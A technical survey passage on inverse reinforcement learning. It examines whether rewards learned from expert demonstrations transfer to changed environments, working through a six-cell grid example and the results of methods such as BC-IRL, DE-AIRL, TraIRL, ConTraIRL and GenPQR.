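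On the arbitrarily diverse sets, by contrast, IRL that cycled through all ten problems did barely better than a policy cloned from one. Active choice reduced the loss by about a third compared with cycling, and by about a quarter compared with environment design. The advantage of rewards over copied policies therefore depended heavily on which problems the recordings came from.

The angle theory does not fully explain these results. The average second principal angle was about 0.57 radians in the arbitrarily diverse sets and 0.03 in the uniformly diverse ones, yet the arbitrarily diverse sets had higher losses. The theorem concerns the best pair of maps and the worst possible reward, so an average over pairs is apparently a poor guide to how much can be learned from ten problems together.

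IRL from a single problem did worse than cloning in both kinds of set. Villin and colleagues attribute its plateau to the bias term, but they don't explain why it does worse than a copied policy. A plausible reason is that planning amplifies errors in the reward. Planning steers the agent towards whatever the learned reward overvalues in the new problem, as happened with the wall at d, while a copied policy repeats the expert's earlier choices regardless of those errors. Those choices also keep some value in these problems, because the reward for each state and action is a random number that stays the same across problems. The expert will have favoured actions with a high immediate reward, and they give the same reward in the new problem.

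GAIL's result fits this explanation. Its discriminator carries little information about the reward by the end of training, and an agent that planned with it lost almost five times as much as the clone in the arbitrarily diverse sets. But no experiment has tested the explanation directly, and the worst result in 1,000 problems reflects rare, severe failures more than typical performance.

### Acting while several rewards still fit

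Often the learner has no second map to learn from and no expert to ask, so it must choose a policy for the new map using only the feasible set of rewards. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing methods for doing this into three groups, which give different answers even in the six-cell grid.

Suppose the learner has recordings only from map A and is unsure only about φ, the potential of cell e, which could be anything from −10 to 10. Its true value is 0. On map B, pushing right at d forever is worth 8.1φ from the start, and walking to c is worth 0.9.

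A best-case method picks any reward that fits and plans as if it were the true one, which works when the pick happens to be right. If it picks φ at random from the range, φ exceeds one ninth about 49% of the time, and the agent then pushes against the wall. Most IRL algorithms are best-case methods, although they don't pick at random.

A worst-case method chooses the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. If φ is 10, walking to c loses 81 − 0.9 = 80.1. If φ is −10, pushing loses 81.9. The method therefore chooses at random at the start, pushing forever with probability 0.494 and otherwise walking to c. This limits the expected loss to about 40.5 whatever φ is, but under the true reward it gives up almost half of the available return to protect against extreme values of φ. The answer also depends on an arbitrary limit on φ, without which every policy would have an infinite worst-case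 loss. The calculation is generally hard for larger problems.

An average method minimises the expected loss over the feasible set, with a weight for each reward. The loss under a reward r is the best possible value minus the value of the chosen policy. The best possible value does not depend on the chosen policy, and the chosen policy's value is linear in r, so the policy with the lowest average loss is the best policy for the average reward. In the example, φ averages 0, and the agent walks to c.

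That success is partly luck, since the range was centred on the true reward. If the learner had considered φ from 0 to 10, the average would have been 5 and the agent would have pushed against the wall.

### The reward centroid

The average reward, or centroid, therefore depends on the prior, the weights the learner gives to rewards before it sees any data. A common choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can favour some policies over others, because some are optimal for a larger share of those rewards. They propose limiting the values and advantages that a reward produces, instead of the reward itself, so that all policies the expert might demonstrate have equal weight.

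With this prior the centroid has a simple formula. In the maximum-entropy case, it follows from Cao and colleagues' expression for the rewards that fit. The unknown function v is as likely to be positive as negative in every state, so it averages to zero and only the policy term remains. After rescaling, the centroids are:

- for an optimal expert, 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there;
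- for a maximum-entropy expert, log π(a | s);
- for a Bayesian expert, log π(a | s) minus the logarithm of the most likely action's probability in that state.

The last two formulas assume that the expert visits every state. A learner can estimate all three by counting actions in the recordings, without knowing the training map's transition function. Earlier averaging methods had to approximate the centroid by sampling many rewards.

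On map A, the first formula gives a reward of 1 for going up at a, right at d, right at e and down at f. On map B, an agent that plans with this reward goes up to d and pushes right forever, collecting 1 at every step. It behaves exactly like the cloned policy, with a transfer loss of 0.9.

The maximum-entropy centroid is no better here, because it is the advantage reward that Fu and colleagues found to transfer poorly. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this, but the centroid is meant for a learner that cannot make the reward depend only on the state, as AIRL does.

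The centroid does differ from a clone when the agent starts somewhere unfamiliar or when its controls change. Lazzati and Metelli compared the two on a ten-by-ten grid. On the new map the arrow actions were reversed, so "left" moved the agent right, and in some tests certain cells were off limits. The clone repeated the expert's actions in visited cells and moved at random elsewhere, which led to what they call "quite meaningless behaviors". It also had no way to take the forbidden cells into account. The agent with the centroid planned a route back to cells the expert had visited and repeated the expert's actions there, going around obstacles when its discount factor was high enough to make the detour worthwhile. A reward picked at random from the feasible set produced behaviour with little resemblance to the expert's.

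This comparison is encouraging but limited. It consists of pictures of policies, with no true reward from which to calculate transfer losses. It shows that the agent keeps doing what the expert did, but this is useful only if those actions still serve the expert's purpose, which they don't on map B.

The stronger objection is that no prior is neutral for every purpose. Lazzati and Metelli's prior treats policies equally on the training map, but they note that it may not do so on the new map, where the agent has to act. A designer who expects the expert to care about reaching places rather than making particular moves has good reason to use a different prior, which in the grid would lead the agent to c. The averaging is sound, but the quality of the answer depends on beliefs that can't be learned from the recordings.

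The prior matters most where there are no recordings. In the simulations with maximum-entropy and Bayesian experts, every move in an unvisited cell received a reward of about −14, the lowest possible, so the agent quickly returned to visited cells. On map B, giving unvisited cells this reward would keep the agent out of b, the only way to the goal.

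## Rewards for states no demonstration visited

The third premise of the argument for IRL is that the recovered reward is right for the new map's states. Cell b is the simplest case where this premise can fail. On map A, b was a wall that the expert could not enter, so every possible reward for entering b fits the recordings equally well.

Suppose the learner assigns a reward of −2 to entering b and the true reward everywhere else. On map B, walking to c is then worth −2 + 0.9 × 1 = −1.1, while pushing against the edge at a is worth 0, so the agent never leaves a and its transfer loss is 0.9. If the learned reward for entering b is instead above about 0.21, stepping back and forth between a and b forever is worth more than going on to c. The agent reaches the goal only if this reward lies between −0.9 and about 0.21, and the recordings from map A do not restrict it to that range.

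The wall-pushing reward failed for a different reason. The expert had walked through d and e, but more than one reward explained what it did there. Making the reward depend only on the state removes that ambiguity, but it doesn't help with b. AIRL's theorem about state-only rewards requires the training map to link all the states, and no move on map A leads to b.

Demonstrations only partly constrain the reward for a cell that is open but unvisited. Suppose that all six cells are open and an optimal expert walks a–b–c, so it never enters d. The reward for entering d can't be above 0.171, or the detour would have been worthwhile, but it has no lower limit, and −100 fits as well as 0. An agent that learned −100 would stay at a on map A, where the only route runs through d. A maximum-entropy expert would sometimes stray into d, so enough recordings would determine the reward there, but no number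 of recordings from map A can determine the reward for b.

### Computing the reward from features

A learner that stores a separate reward for each cell has no basis for choosing b's reward. That reward stays at its starting value or takes whatever value the algorithm assigns in the absence of data. If the value is 0, the agent happens to do the right thing on map B. A cell that exists only on the new map has no stored reward at all.

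The usual solution is to compute the reward from features of the cell, such as what it contains or what surrounds it. If c has a flag and the learned reward is "1 for entering a cell with a flag", the rule gives a reward of 0 for b and a reward for any cell of any other map. A neural network that takes an image of the surroundings does the same with features it has learned.

The accuracy of the inferred rewards depends on the features. Suppose that c also has a red floor and that the expert enters no other red cell on map A. The recordings can at best determine that the weights for "flag" and "red" add up to 1. If b has a red floor on map B, the reward for entering it is the weight on "red". A learner that splits the credit equally gives b a reward of 0.5. The agent then values stepping back and forth between a and b at 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63 and walking to c at 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so it never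 reaches c. The maze agents that went to a yellow gem instead of a red line show the same confusion, but here the error is in the reward, and planning makes the agent pursue that wrong reward efficiently.

### High reward only near the demonstrations

Even with suitable features, the standard objective can produce a poor reward away from the expert's route. Maximum-entropy IRL looks for the reward that minimises

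−(average total reward of the recorded trajectories) + log Σ exp(total reward of τ)

where the sum covers all possible trajectories τ. The learner can lower the first term by raising the reward where the expert went, and the second by reducing the reward everywhere else. A flexible neural network can do both at once. It then separates the expert's states from all others, without representing what the expert was trying to achieve.

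*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a point that moves around a plane towards a goal at the centre. Four demonstrations approached the goal from different directions. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward, high along the four routes and uniformly low elsewhere, so an agent that starts between the arms of the X can't tell which way to go. This doesn't contradict AIRL's theorem, which assumes that the learned reward reproduces the expert's policy in every state, because four trajectories show that policy only in the states they visit.

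BC-IRL keeps the idea of learning a reward but judges the reward by the policy it produces. It alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy with one round of PPO, using the current reward.
2. Compare the policy's actions with the expert's in the recorded states, and adjust the reward so that the same round of PPO would have brought them closer together.

The second step minimises the average of (π(s) − a)² over the recorded pairs of states and actions, where π(s) is the policy's action in state s. Behavioural cloning uses the same loss, but here the algorithm uses it to adjust the reward instead of the policy. To calculate the adjustment, the algorithm differentiates through the PPO update, which rules out learners such as SAC that don't use the reward directly when they update the policy. Szot and colleagues argue that the reward becomes useful away from the demonstrations because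 PPO explores, so the reward has to guide the policy back from the states it reaches.

On the point task, BC-IRL learned a reward shaped like a bowl centred on the goal. The researchers then trained new policies from starting positions that did not overlap with those used to learn the reward. The final squared distance to the goal averaged 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward, 0.53 with AIRL's and 0.36 with an exact version of maximum-entropy IRL. The last two figures varied greatly across only three runs. With three times as much training, the AIRL agent got to within 0.08, because its reward did peak near the goal. Part of the failure was therefore a lack of guidance, which matters less to an agent that can plan on a known map. In the six-cell grid, the true reward is also 0 almost everywhere, and value iteration still solves it.

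A larger test used a simulated Fetch robot arm that had to move its gripper to a given point. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. The test goals came from larger cubes, and only about 5% of the largest one lay inside the training cube. The table gives the percentage of goals reached.

| What was carried over | 0.25 m cube | 0.4 m cube | 0.55 m cube |
|---|---|---|---|
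| BC-IRL reward | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| AIRL reward | 96 | 94 | 34 |
| BC-IRL policy | 94 | 70 | 48 |
| AIRL policy | 89 | 57 | 38 |
| GAIL policy | 88 | 58 | 37 |
| Cloned policy | 86 | 56 | 35 |

In the largest cube, AIRL's reward did no better than a cloned policy, even though the agent could practise there with the reward and the cloned policy could not. BC-IRL's reward did about twice as well. With a three-fingered robot and a single demonstration, BC-IRL's final error from unfamiliar starting positions was also roughly half of AIRL's.

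These tests used new starts and goals in an unchanged world. It is doubtful that BC-IRL's rewards would still work if the layout changed. A bowl-shaped function centred on the goal measures distance to the goal, so it is closer to a value function than to a reward function. When Szot and colleagues put an obstacle in the point agent's way, BC-IRL learned an asymmetric reward, which suggests that the reward encoded the obstacle's position. If the obstacle moved to the other side, that reward would probably steer the agent the wrong way.

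### A reward learned on forty levels

Randomly generated game levels are closer to the problem of new maps. In *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020) found that AIRL needs an impractical number of demonstrations on these levels.

If the agent trains on new random levels, AIRL's discriminator can distinguish its trajectories from the expert's by the levels alone. Sestini and colleagues give the example of a game with 1–10 objects and 1–6 enemies, which makes 60 kinds of level. The expert's three demonstrations might come from levels with 3 objects and 4 enemies, 5 objects and 1 enemy, and 7 objects and 2 enemies. A trajectory from a level with 1 object and 4 enemies would then have to be the agent's, whatever the agent did, so the resulting reward depends on the level instead of the behaviour.

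DE-AIRL restricts the agent to the levels on which the expert played, called seed levels. Because the expert and agent play the same levels, the discriminator can tell them apart only by their behaviour. The researchers then use the learned reward to train a new agent on the full range of random levels. The reward is a convolutional network that receives the level as a grid of tiles, so it can compute a reward for any arrangement. The researchers also standardised the rewards, trained the discriminator on moves from earlier policies and extended every episode to a fixed length.

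The tests used MiniGrid levels with two or three rooms of random shape and position, connected by doors. The expert was an agent trained on the true reward. With 40 seed levels and one demonstration on each, the learned reward produced near-expert performance on new levels. With 30 seed levels, the agent learned to solve the seed levels, but the reward failed on new ones. Ordinary AIRL failed with 100 demonstrations and needed 1,000. In three tasks from DeepCrawl, a dungeon game, 10 or 20 seed levels were enough.

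Sestini and colleagues also trained a GAIL policy on the seed levels and tested it directly on new ones. DE-AIRL used 40 seed levels for MiniGrid and 20 for the other tasks. The table gives average true rewards over 100 episodes.

| Task | DE-AIRL | GAIL, same number of levels | GAIL, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid rooms | 12.19 | 9.00 | 9.21 |
| DeepCrawl potions | 3.78 | 1.71 | 2.38 |
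| DeepCrawl maze | 141.87 | 33.77 | 66.00 |
| DeepCrawl ranged attack | 2.30 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

This is some of the better evidence for premise 3, because walls, rooms and goals all moved between training and testing. A reward learned from a few dozen levels was right often enough to train a good agent on levels the expert had never seen. The comparison with GAIL is uneven, since the DE-AIRL agent trained on the new levels and the GAIL policy did not. The new levels also came from the same generators as the seed levels and used the same kinds of tile, so objects looked the same in both. The designer also cannot know in advance whether 30 levels will be enough or 40 are needed.

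### Rewards over abstract states

The designer can train a network to ignore whatever differs between the training environments, rather than hope that it picks suitable features. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) illustrates this with the simulated ant. The expert moves its legs differently depending on which pair is disabled, but its torso moves forward in much the same way. A reward for the torso's motion should therefore transfer to an ant with another pair of legs disabled.

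TraIRL learns from expert trajectories in two source environments. A single encoder compresses each state from either environment into a few numbers, called the abstract state, and a separate decoder for each environment reconstructs the original state from them. A discriminator compares the distribution of the expert's abstract states with that of the agent's, and TraIRL learns a reward over abstract states that brings the two distributions together. A new agent then trains in the target environment with this reward and no demonstrations.

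For HalfCheetah, the methods learned rewards from robots with a disabled front or rear leg and were tested on a robot with no disability. TraIRL's reward gave 91% of the expert's return, compared with 70% for the next best method. In two tests on ants, each with a new pair of legs disabled, it gave 87% and 88%, compared with 77% and 73%. In another test, the methods learned rewards from a robot arm feeding a person and used them to train the arm to scratch an itch. TraIRL's return was −3.8, compared with −10.1 for the next best method and −1.2 for the expert, but the researchers had added a bonus to every method's reward for reaching the new task's goal.

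Gui and Doshi call a reward transferable if the policy it produces in the source environment has a distribution over abstract states close to that of the best policy in the target environment. They prove, with a single use of the triangle inequality, that this holds if the source and target experts visit similar abstract states and the learned policy matches the source expert. The result doesn't bound the transfer loss, because the definition leaves out the policy that the agent learns in the target environment.

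The requirement of similar abstract states is also hard to meet when walls move. Before reaching c, the expert is at a, d, e and f on map A, but only at a and b on map B. The two distributions become similar only if the encoder groups b with a cell the expert visited on map A, for example with f because both are next to the goal. Then b would get f's reward, which is reasonable here. But the encoder has to learn that grouping from the source maps, and the designer cannot check whether a new map meets the requirement without an expert there. Gui and Doshi's tests changed robots and tasks but not layouts.

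### New pairings of obstacles and goals

TraIRL produces one abstraction for everything that varies. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) considers environments where both the dynamics and the goal change. The demonstrations cover some pairings of dynamics and goal, and the agent then faces a new pairing, having seen its dynamics and its goal separately. In the grid, this would be like having recordings of an expert going to c on map A, to c on map B and to d on map A, and then asking the agent to go to d on map B.

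ConTraIRL trains two encoders. The first learns to give similar outputs for expert states with the same dynamics, whatever the goal, and the second for states with the same goal, whatever the dynamics. The environment also labels each state with a phase, such as standing, walking or running, and both encoders compare only states from the same phase. The reward for a state is

z_d · (expert's average z_d) + z_g · (expert's average z_g)

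where z_d and z_g are the outputs of the dynamics and goal encoders. The averages come from demonstrations that share the new environment's dynamics or its goal. A state therefore earns a high reward if it resembles both what experts do under these dynamics and what they do when pursuing this goal.

On four simulated robots, ConTraIRL's agents earned 93% to 97% of the expert's return on unseen pairings, and TraIRL's earned 50% to 57%. When only the dynamics changed, the two methods did equally well. A version of ConTraIRL with a single encoder earned only 27% to 59%, so the separation matters. The most relevant test for new maps used a robot arm that fed a person, gave them a drink or scratched them, with obstacles in different places. On new pairings of obstacles and task, ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time. The next best method, SFM, which matches the expert's long-run feature counts,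 succeeded 31% of the time.

These results depend on data from the new environment. In the main experiments, the learner received anchors, which were 20% of the states from one expert trajectory in that environment. The table shows the return on HalfCheetah, as a fraction of the expert's, when the researchers supplied fewer anchors. The PCIL method rewards the agent for moves that look like the expert's.

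| Method | 20% of states | 10% | 5% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| PCIL | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| SFM | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| TraIRL | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Without anchors, the reward is nearly useless, and Gui and colleagues say that transfer with no target data is outside the scope of their work. ConTraIRL therefore makes good use of a few visits to the new environment, but it still needs them. Each obstacle layout had also already appeared in the demonstrations with another task.

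### Filling gaps with other agents' data

A state that one expert never visits may be familiar to another. If a city closes a train line, commuters will reroute through stations that many of them have never used but others use every day. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) use this in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to learn a separate reward for each of many agents with different goals in a shared environment.

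One method arranges the agents' behaviour in a large matrix, with a row for each agent and a column for each action in each state. Each entry is the logarithm of how many times more likely the agent is to take that action than a fixed reference action. The method assumes the matrix has low rank, which means that every row is a combination of the same few basic patterns. In the simplest case there is one pattern, so the rows are proportional. Suppose one commuter has an entry of 2 for turning right at the first junction and 1 for turning right at the second. If another commuter has an entry of 1 for turning right at the first junction and has never been to the second, the missing entry must be 0.5.

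Once the matrix is filled in, the method computes rewards from the agents' log-probabilities, much as Cao and colleagues' formula does for the rewards that fit. To pick one reward from the feasible set, it needs one known fact about every state, such as the reward for a particular action. In the grid, it would be enough to know that the reward for moving up is always 0. That rules out the wall-pushing reward, which gives −1 for moving up from e. The slow part of the calculation happens once for each basic pattern instead of once for each agent, so with 128 agents the method was 4 to 13 times as fast as a comparable one that treats agents separately.

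The main condition is that the agents visiting a state differ enough to show how each basic pattern behaves there. A thousand visits from agents with identical tastes are not enough. The researchers tested this by deleting recordings from the agents that contributed most to one pattern in certain states, and deleting equally many at random elsewhere. The error grew much more in the targeted pattern than in the others, so the cause was the loss of variety rather than the loss of data.

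The main measure was the correlation between the learned and true rewards in states that the agent itself had not visited but others had. With 128 agents and 500 decisions from each:

| Simulated environment | Pooled agents | Each agent separately |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Recommender system | 0.78 | 0.18 |

Tran and colleagues tested transfer only in the recommender system, where they increasingly withheld each agent's favourite genre. The return from separately learned rewards fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10% of time an agent then spent in states it had not visited before. The return from pooled rewards did not measurably fall.

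This is the only remedy here that supplies evidence about an unvisited state, and it suits road closures and similar changes well. However, it requires that some other agent has been there. Cell b was a wall for every possible agent on map A, so pooling any number of them would not help. The four rooms task, the only navigation task, also gave the weakest result, and Tran and colleagues did not test transfer there because normal trajectories already covered what mattered for the reward. All their data came from simulations.

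### Road networks

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest application of IRL to a real map. It learned rewards for a worldwide road network with 200 million states from 110 million recorded trips. A route planner then finds the path with the highest total reward. The learned rewards increased the share of driving routes that exactly matched the traveller's by 15.9% over a hand-tuned baseline, and the share for two-wheeler routes by 24.1%.

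The researchers split two weeks of trips by date, so training and test trips ran over the same road network, and the headline figures are not evidence of performance on new roads. Many combinations of origin and destination were presumably new, though. A reward is useful for these because it needs one number for each turn in the network, whereas a policy needs a separate set of numbers for every destination.

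Another result in the paper comes from comparing kinds of reward in nine metropolitan areas. The table gives the percentage of test routes that each kind of reward matched exactly.

| Reward | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| Separate number for each link | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Both together | 50.3 | 55.6 |

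The separate numbers account for facts that the features miss or get wrong. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the learned number for that link corrected the mistake. Such a number is meaningless on any other road. For driving, the features alone produced a little under half of the total gain, and only that part could carry over to a new city.

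The other result comes from a direct test, in which Barnes and colleagues took rewards learned in one of five regions and applied them in the other four. Accuracy fell in 18 of the 20 cases, and by about 2.5% on average across all 20. The largest loss was 9.1%, when a reward learned in Barcelona was applied in Syracuse, New York. That is more than the features' average gain over the hand-tuned baseline for driving. The researchers attribute the losses to local preferences, and they reject training in a small area and using the reward worldwide. The features mean the same thing in every region, but drivers weigh them differently from place to place.

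### Forecasts in unknown scenes

Deo and Trivedi (2020), in *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans*, predicted where pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles would go next in scenes that did not appear in training. They used the Stanford Drone dataset, which contains 60 scenes filmed from above on a university campus.

The P2T model divides the area around a person or vehicle into a grid of 25 by 25 cells. For each cell, a convolutional network computes one reward for passing through it and another for ending there, based on the surrounding part of the image and the traveller's position and speed. The same network processes every cell, so it can handle paths and buildings in arrangements it has never seen. The model uses these rewards to compute a maximum-entropy policy, then samples plans from it and converts them into smooth trajectories.

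This worked well in unseen scenes, where only 6% of the predicted points fell on obstacles such as buildings, compared with 11% for a version of the model without the grid plans. But the benefit came mostly from planning on a grid with local features and only slightly from IRL. Deo and Trivedi also tried a cloned policy that used the same features to directly choose a move in each cell. The closest of 20 forecasts was off by 11.0 pixels on average with the learned reward and 11.6 with the cloned policy, and both put 6% of points on obstacles. With five forecasts, the two were practically equal.

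On NuScenes, a set of vehicle trajectories from Boston and Singapore, the differences were again small, although the learned reward produced fewer forecasts that went against the lane direction. With local features, a policy can evidently transfer to a new scene almost as well as a reward. However, the forecasts covered only 4.8 seconds on the campus and 6 seconds in traffic. People seldom need a long detour in that time, so a cloned policy has little chance of entering the kind of dead end where it failed on map B.

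## Computing values on the new map from a recovered reward

The simplest proposal for valuing unseen cells is to keep only the reward from the training map, not the expert's policy or the old values. The agent then solves the Bellman equation again with the new map's transition function. The recordings of the expert affect its behaviour only through the reward, so a cell can get a value even if it never appears in them.

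### Three sweeps on map B

Suppose IRL has recovered the true reward. Value iteration on map B then runs as follows, starting from 0 in every cell:

| Cell | Start | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first sweep, b and f rise to 1 because each has a move into c. The second sweep raises a to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the third raises d to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A fourth sweep changes nothing, so these values solve the Bellman equation. The agent goes right twice and reaches c, with a transfer loss of 0.

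The expert never entered b, but b's value is still correct because it depends only on where the moves from b lead and the rewards they give. Cells the expert did visit, such as a, also needed new values.

The calculation needs the new map's transition function as well as a sound reward. If the agent plans on map B with the true reward but map A's transition function, it heads for c through d and e and pushes against the wall at d forever. Its transfer loss is 0.9, the same as the clone's. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) splits the error in a predicted value into reward error and dynamics error. The usual bounds assume that a wrongly predicted state always brings the largest possible reward error. According to the paper, this is too pessimistic because the reward in the wrong state may still be reasonable.

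### How much a reward error can cost

Suppose that the planner has the right transition function, and that the learned reward is within ε of the true reward for every state and action. Under any fixed policy, switching from one reward to the other changes the value by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) uses the same step in a proof about planning for many rewards at once.

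Now compare the truly best policy with the one the planner chooses. Under the learned reward, the planner's choice is at least as good. Switching to the true reward can raise the value of the best policy by at most ε / (1 − γ) and lower the value of the planner's choice by at most the same amount. Therefore:

transfer loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 the loss is at most 20 times the reward error, and with γ = 0.99 it is at most 200 times. No smaller factor would work in general. For example, an agent might choose forever between two moves with true rewards of 0.02 and 0, but a learned reward of 0.01 for both. The learned reward gives it no reason to prefer the better move. If it always picks the worse one, it loses 0.02 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted loss is 0.2, which is 20 times the reward error of 0.01.

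Small errors in the learned reward matter because the agent can collect them repeatedly. Suppose the learned reward for pushing against the edge at a is 0.1 instead of 0, an error a tenth the size of the goal's reward. Pushing forever is then worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, while walking to c is worth 0.9, so the agent never leaves a.

The wall-pushing reward is off by 9, so the bound is too loose to be useful. With this reward, value iteration on map B gives d a value of 90. It also gives b a value of 72.9, even though the rewards for b's own moves are correct, because the best plan from b is now to go back to a and then up to d.

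Overestimating the reward harms planning more than underestimating it. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that planning works well if the learned reward never exceeds the true one and gives nearly the right values along one near-optimal policy. A planner maximises reward, so an underestimate elsewhere only steers it away from places it didn't need to visit. On map B, a reward that is correct for the two moves from a to c and −100 for every other move would produce optimal behaviour.

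However, the learner must then know the reward along the best route on the new map. If it assigned low rewards wherever it lacked data, the agent would again stay out of b. Zhao and colleagues guarantee transfer only to environments that are similar to the original in certain ways.

### Planning less far ahead

The factor 2 / (1 − γ) grows with the discount factor γ, so a learner with an unreliable reward might do better with a lower discount factor. With the reward of 0.1 for pushing at a, lowering the discount factor to 0.5 reduces the value of pushing forever to 0.2. Walking to c is worth 0.5, so the agent reaches the goal.

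In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) analyse this trade-off for an agent that uses the same reduced discount factor γ to learn the reward and to plan. Their bound on the lost value is the sum of an error from having too few demonstrations, which grows at least as fast as 1 / (1 − γ)², and an error from planning short-sightedly, which falls to 0 as γ approaches the expert's discount factor. With little data, an intermediate γ can therefore work best. Xu and colleagues chose γ by cross-validation, testing each candidate on demonstrations held back from training, and their results on four tasks supported the analysis.

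The theorem assumes the transition function stays the same. On a new map, lowering the discount factor only for planning is riskier, because potential shaping cancels only at the discount factor used to learn the reward. A low discount factor also makes distant goals hard to detect. With a discount factor of 0.5, a goal 20 steps away is worth about two millionths of its reward, so almost any error outweighs it.

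### Fixing the reward with one known action

The bound is useful only if the recovered reward is close to the true one, and potential shaping can move the recovered reward arbitrarily far from it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that log π(a | s) is good enough as a reward for comparing policies when the transition function and discount factor are unchanged. If either changes, the learner needs the actual reward.

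The paper's method, GenPQR (generalized policy-to-Q-to-reward), gets it by adding a fact that the recordings can't supply. With η = 1, Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward as log π(a | s) + v(s) minus the discounted average of v over the next states, where v is unknown. Suppose the designer knows that moving up always has a reward of 0. Setting r(s, up) to 0 gives

v(s) = −log π(up | s) + γ × the average of v(s′) after moving up

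This is the Bellman equation for a policy that always moves up and receives −log π(up | s) at each step. It has exactly one solution, which determines the reward for every other action.

Cell f on map A can serve as a check. With η = 1, the expert at f tries to move up 27.6% of the time, but the edge keeps it in f, so v(f) = 1.287 + 0.9 × v(f), which gives v(f) = 12.87. It steps down into c about once in 143,000 visits, and the logarithm of that probability is −11.87. The episode ends at c, so the recovered reward for stepping down is −11.87 + 12.87 = 1, which is the correct value.

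GenPQR carries out an equivalent calculation from data:

1. Estimate the expert's action probabilities with any classifier that outputs probabilities.
2. Estimate a Q-function for the policy that always takes the known action, usually by repeated regression.
3. Compute the reward from that Q-function.

The designer can also fix the average reward over several actions in each state, if that is easier to justify than the reward for one action.

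The paper bounds the reward error in terms of the errors in the first two steps. The bound gets worse as the discount factor approaches 1 and when the expert rarely takes the known action. It is also weak for a nearly deterministic expert, because the method uses the logarithms of very small probabilities. Estimating the probability of stepping down at f would require a recording with hundreds of thousands of visits to f.

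In simulations, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method. DeepPQR estimates part of the solution using only the occasions when the expert took the known action. With 200 trajectories and a rare known action, the mean squared error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common known action, it was 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. The experiments measured the error in the recovered reward but did not use that reward to plan under changed transitions.

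Transfer depends on the assumed fact being true. If moving up actually uses energy, GenPQR returns a shaped version of the reward that may fail on the next map. GenPQR also can't estimate action probabilities at b from map A.

### When only recordings show where moves lead

A planner can see where the walls are on a grid, but for many tasks the only evidence about the new environment is a record of what happened after each action. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The learner has expert demonstrations from a source environment and transitions without rewards from a target environment. The transitions need not come from an expert. Both environments have the same states, actions and reward.

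With a₀ as the action whose reward g(s) the designer knows, and a maximum-entropy expert, the problem has three equations:

source: q₁(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ₁ × the average of q₁(s′, a₀) in the source

reward: r(s, a) = q₁(s, a) − q₁(s, a₀) + g(s)

target: q₂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ₂ × the average of soft V₂(s′) in the target

The source and reward equations come from GenPQR. The target equation is the soft Bellman equation for the new environment, where the soft value V₂ is the smoothed maximum of q₂ over actions.

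A two-stage estimator fits q₁, computes the reward and then solves the target equation with that reward held fixed. In practice, the fitted q₁ doesn't satisfy its equation exactly, and the difference between the two sides is called the Bellman residual. The resulting error passes directly into the reward. With the target discount factor of 0.975 that Hao and colleagues use, a reward error can grow up to 40-fold in the values.

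The coupled estimator fits q₁ and q₂ together as a minimax problem. It repeatedly adjusts two weighting functions to expose the largest violations of the source and target equations, and adjusts q₁ and q₂ to reduce those violations while keeping both small. Both estimators give the same answer with unlimited data and exact solutions, but they respond differently to an imperfect fit.

For example, suppose the source equation is q = 1 + 0.9q, whose solution is 10, and the fitting procedure stops at 9.5. The residual is 1 + 0.9 × 9.5 − 9.5 = 0.05. A two-stage method would carry 9.5 forward. But dividing the residual by 1 − 0.9 gives the error in the fit, 0.5, and adding this to 9.5 gives the correct value, 10.

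Hao and colleagues prove that solving the equations jointly has the same effect as adding this kind of correction to the target equation. A small error in q₁ then has no first-order effect on the target values. Errors in the estimated transitions remain, because the correction relies on those estimates. The joint problem is also larger, so solving it won't give better results on every small dataset.

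The guarantees hold only if the target recordings include the states and actions that the best target policy uses, and the source recordings include those that follow from repeating the known action. For the coupled estimator, the source recordings must also cover everything the best target policy does. The two-stage guarantee requires source data wherever there is target data. Map B violates the coupled condition because the best route there runs through b, which the source recordings don't cover. The two-stage condition fails if any target recording includes b.

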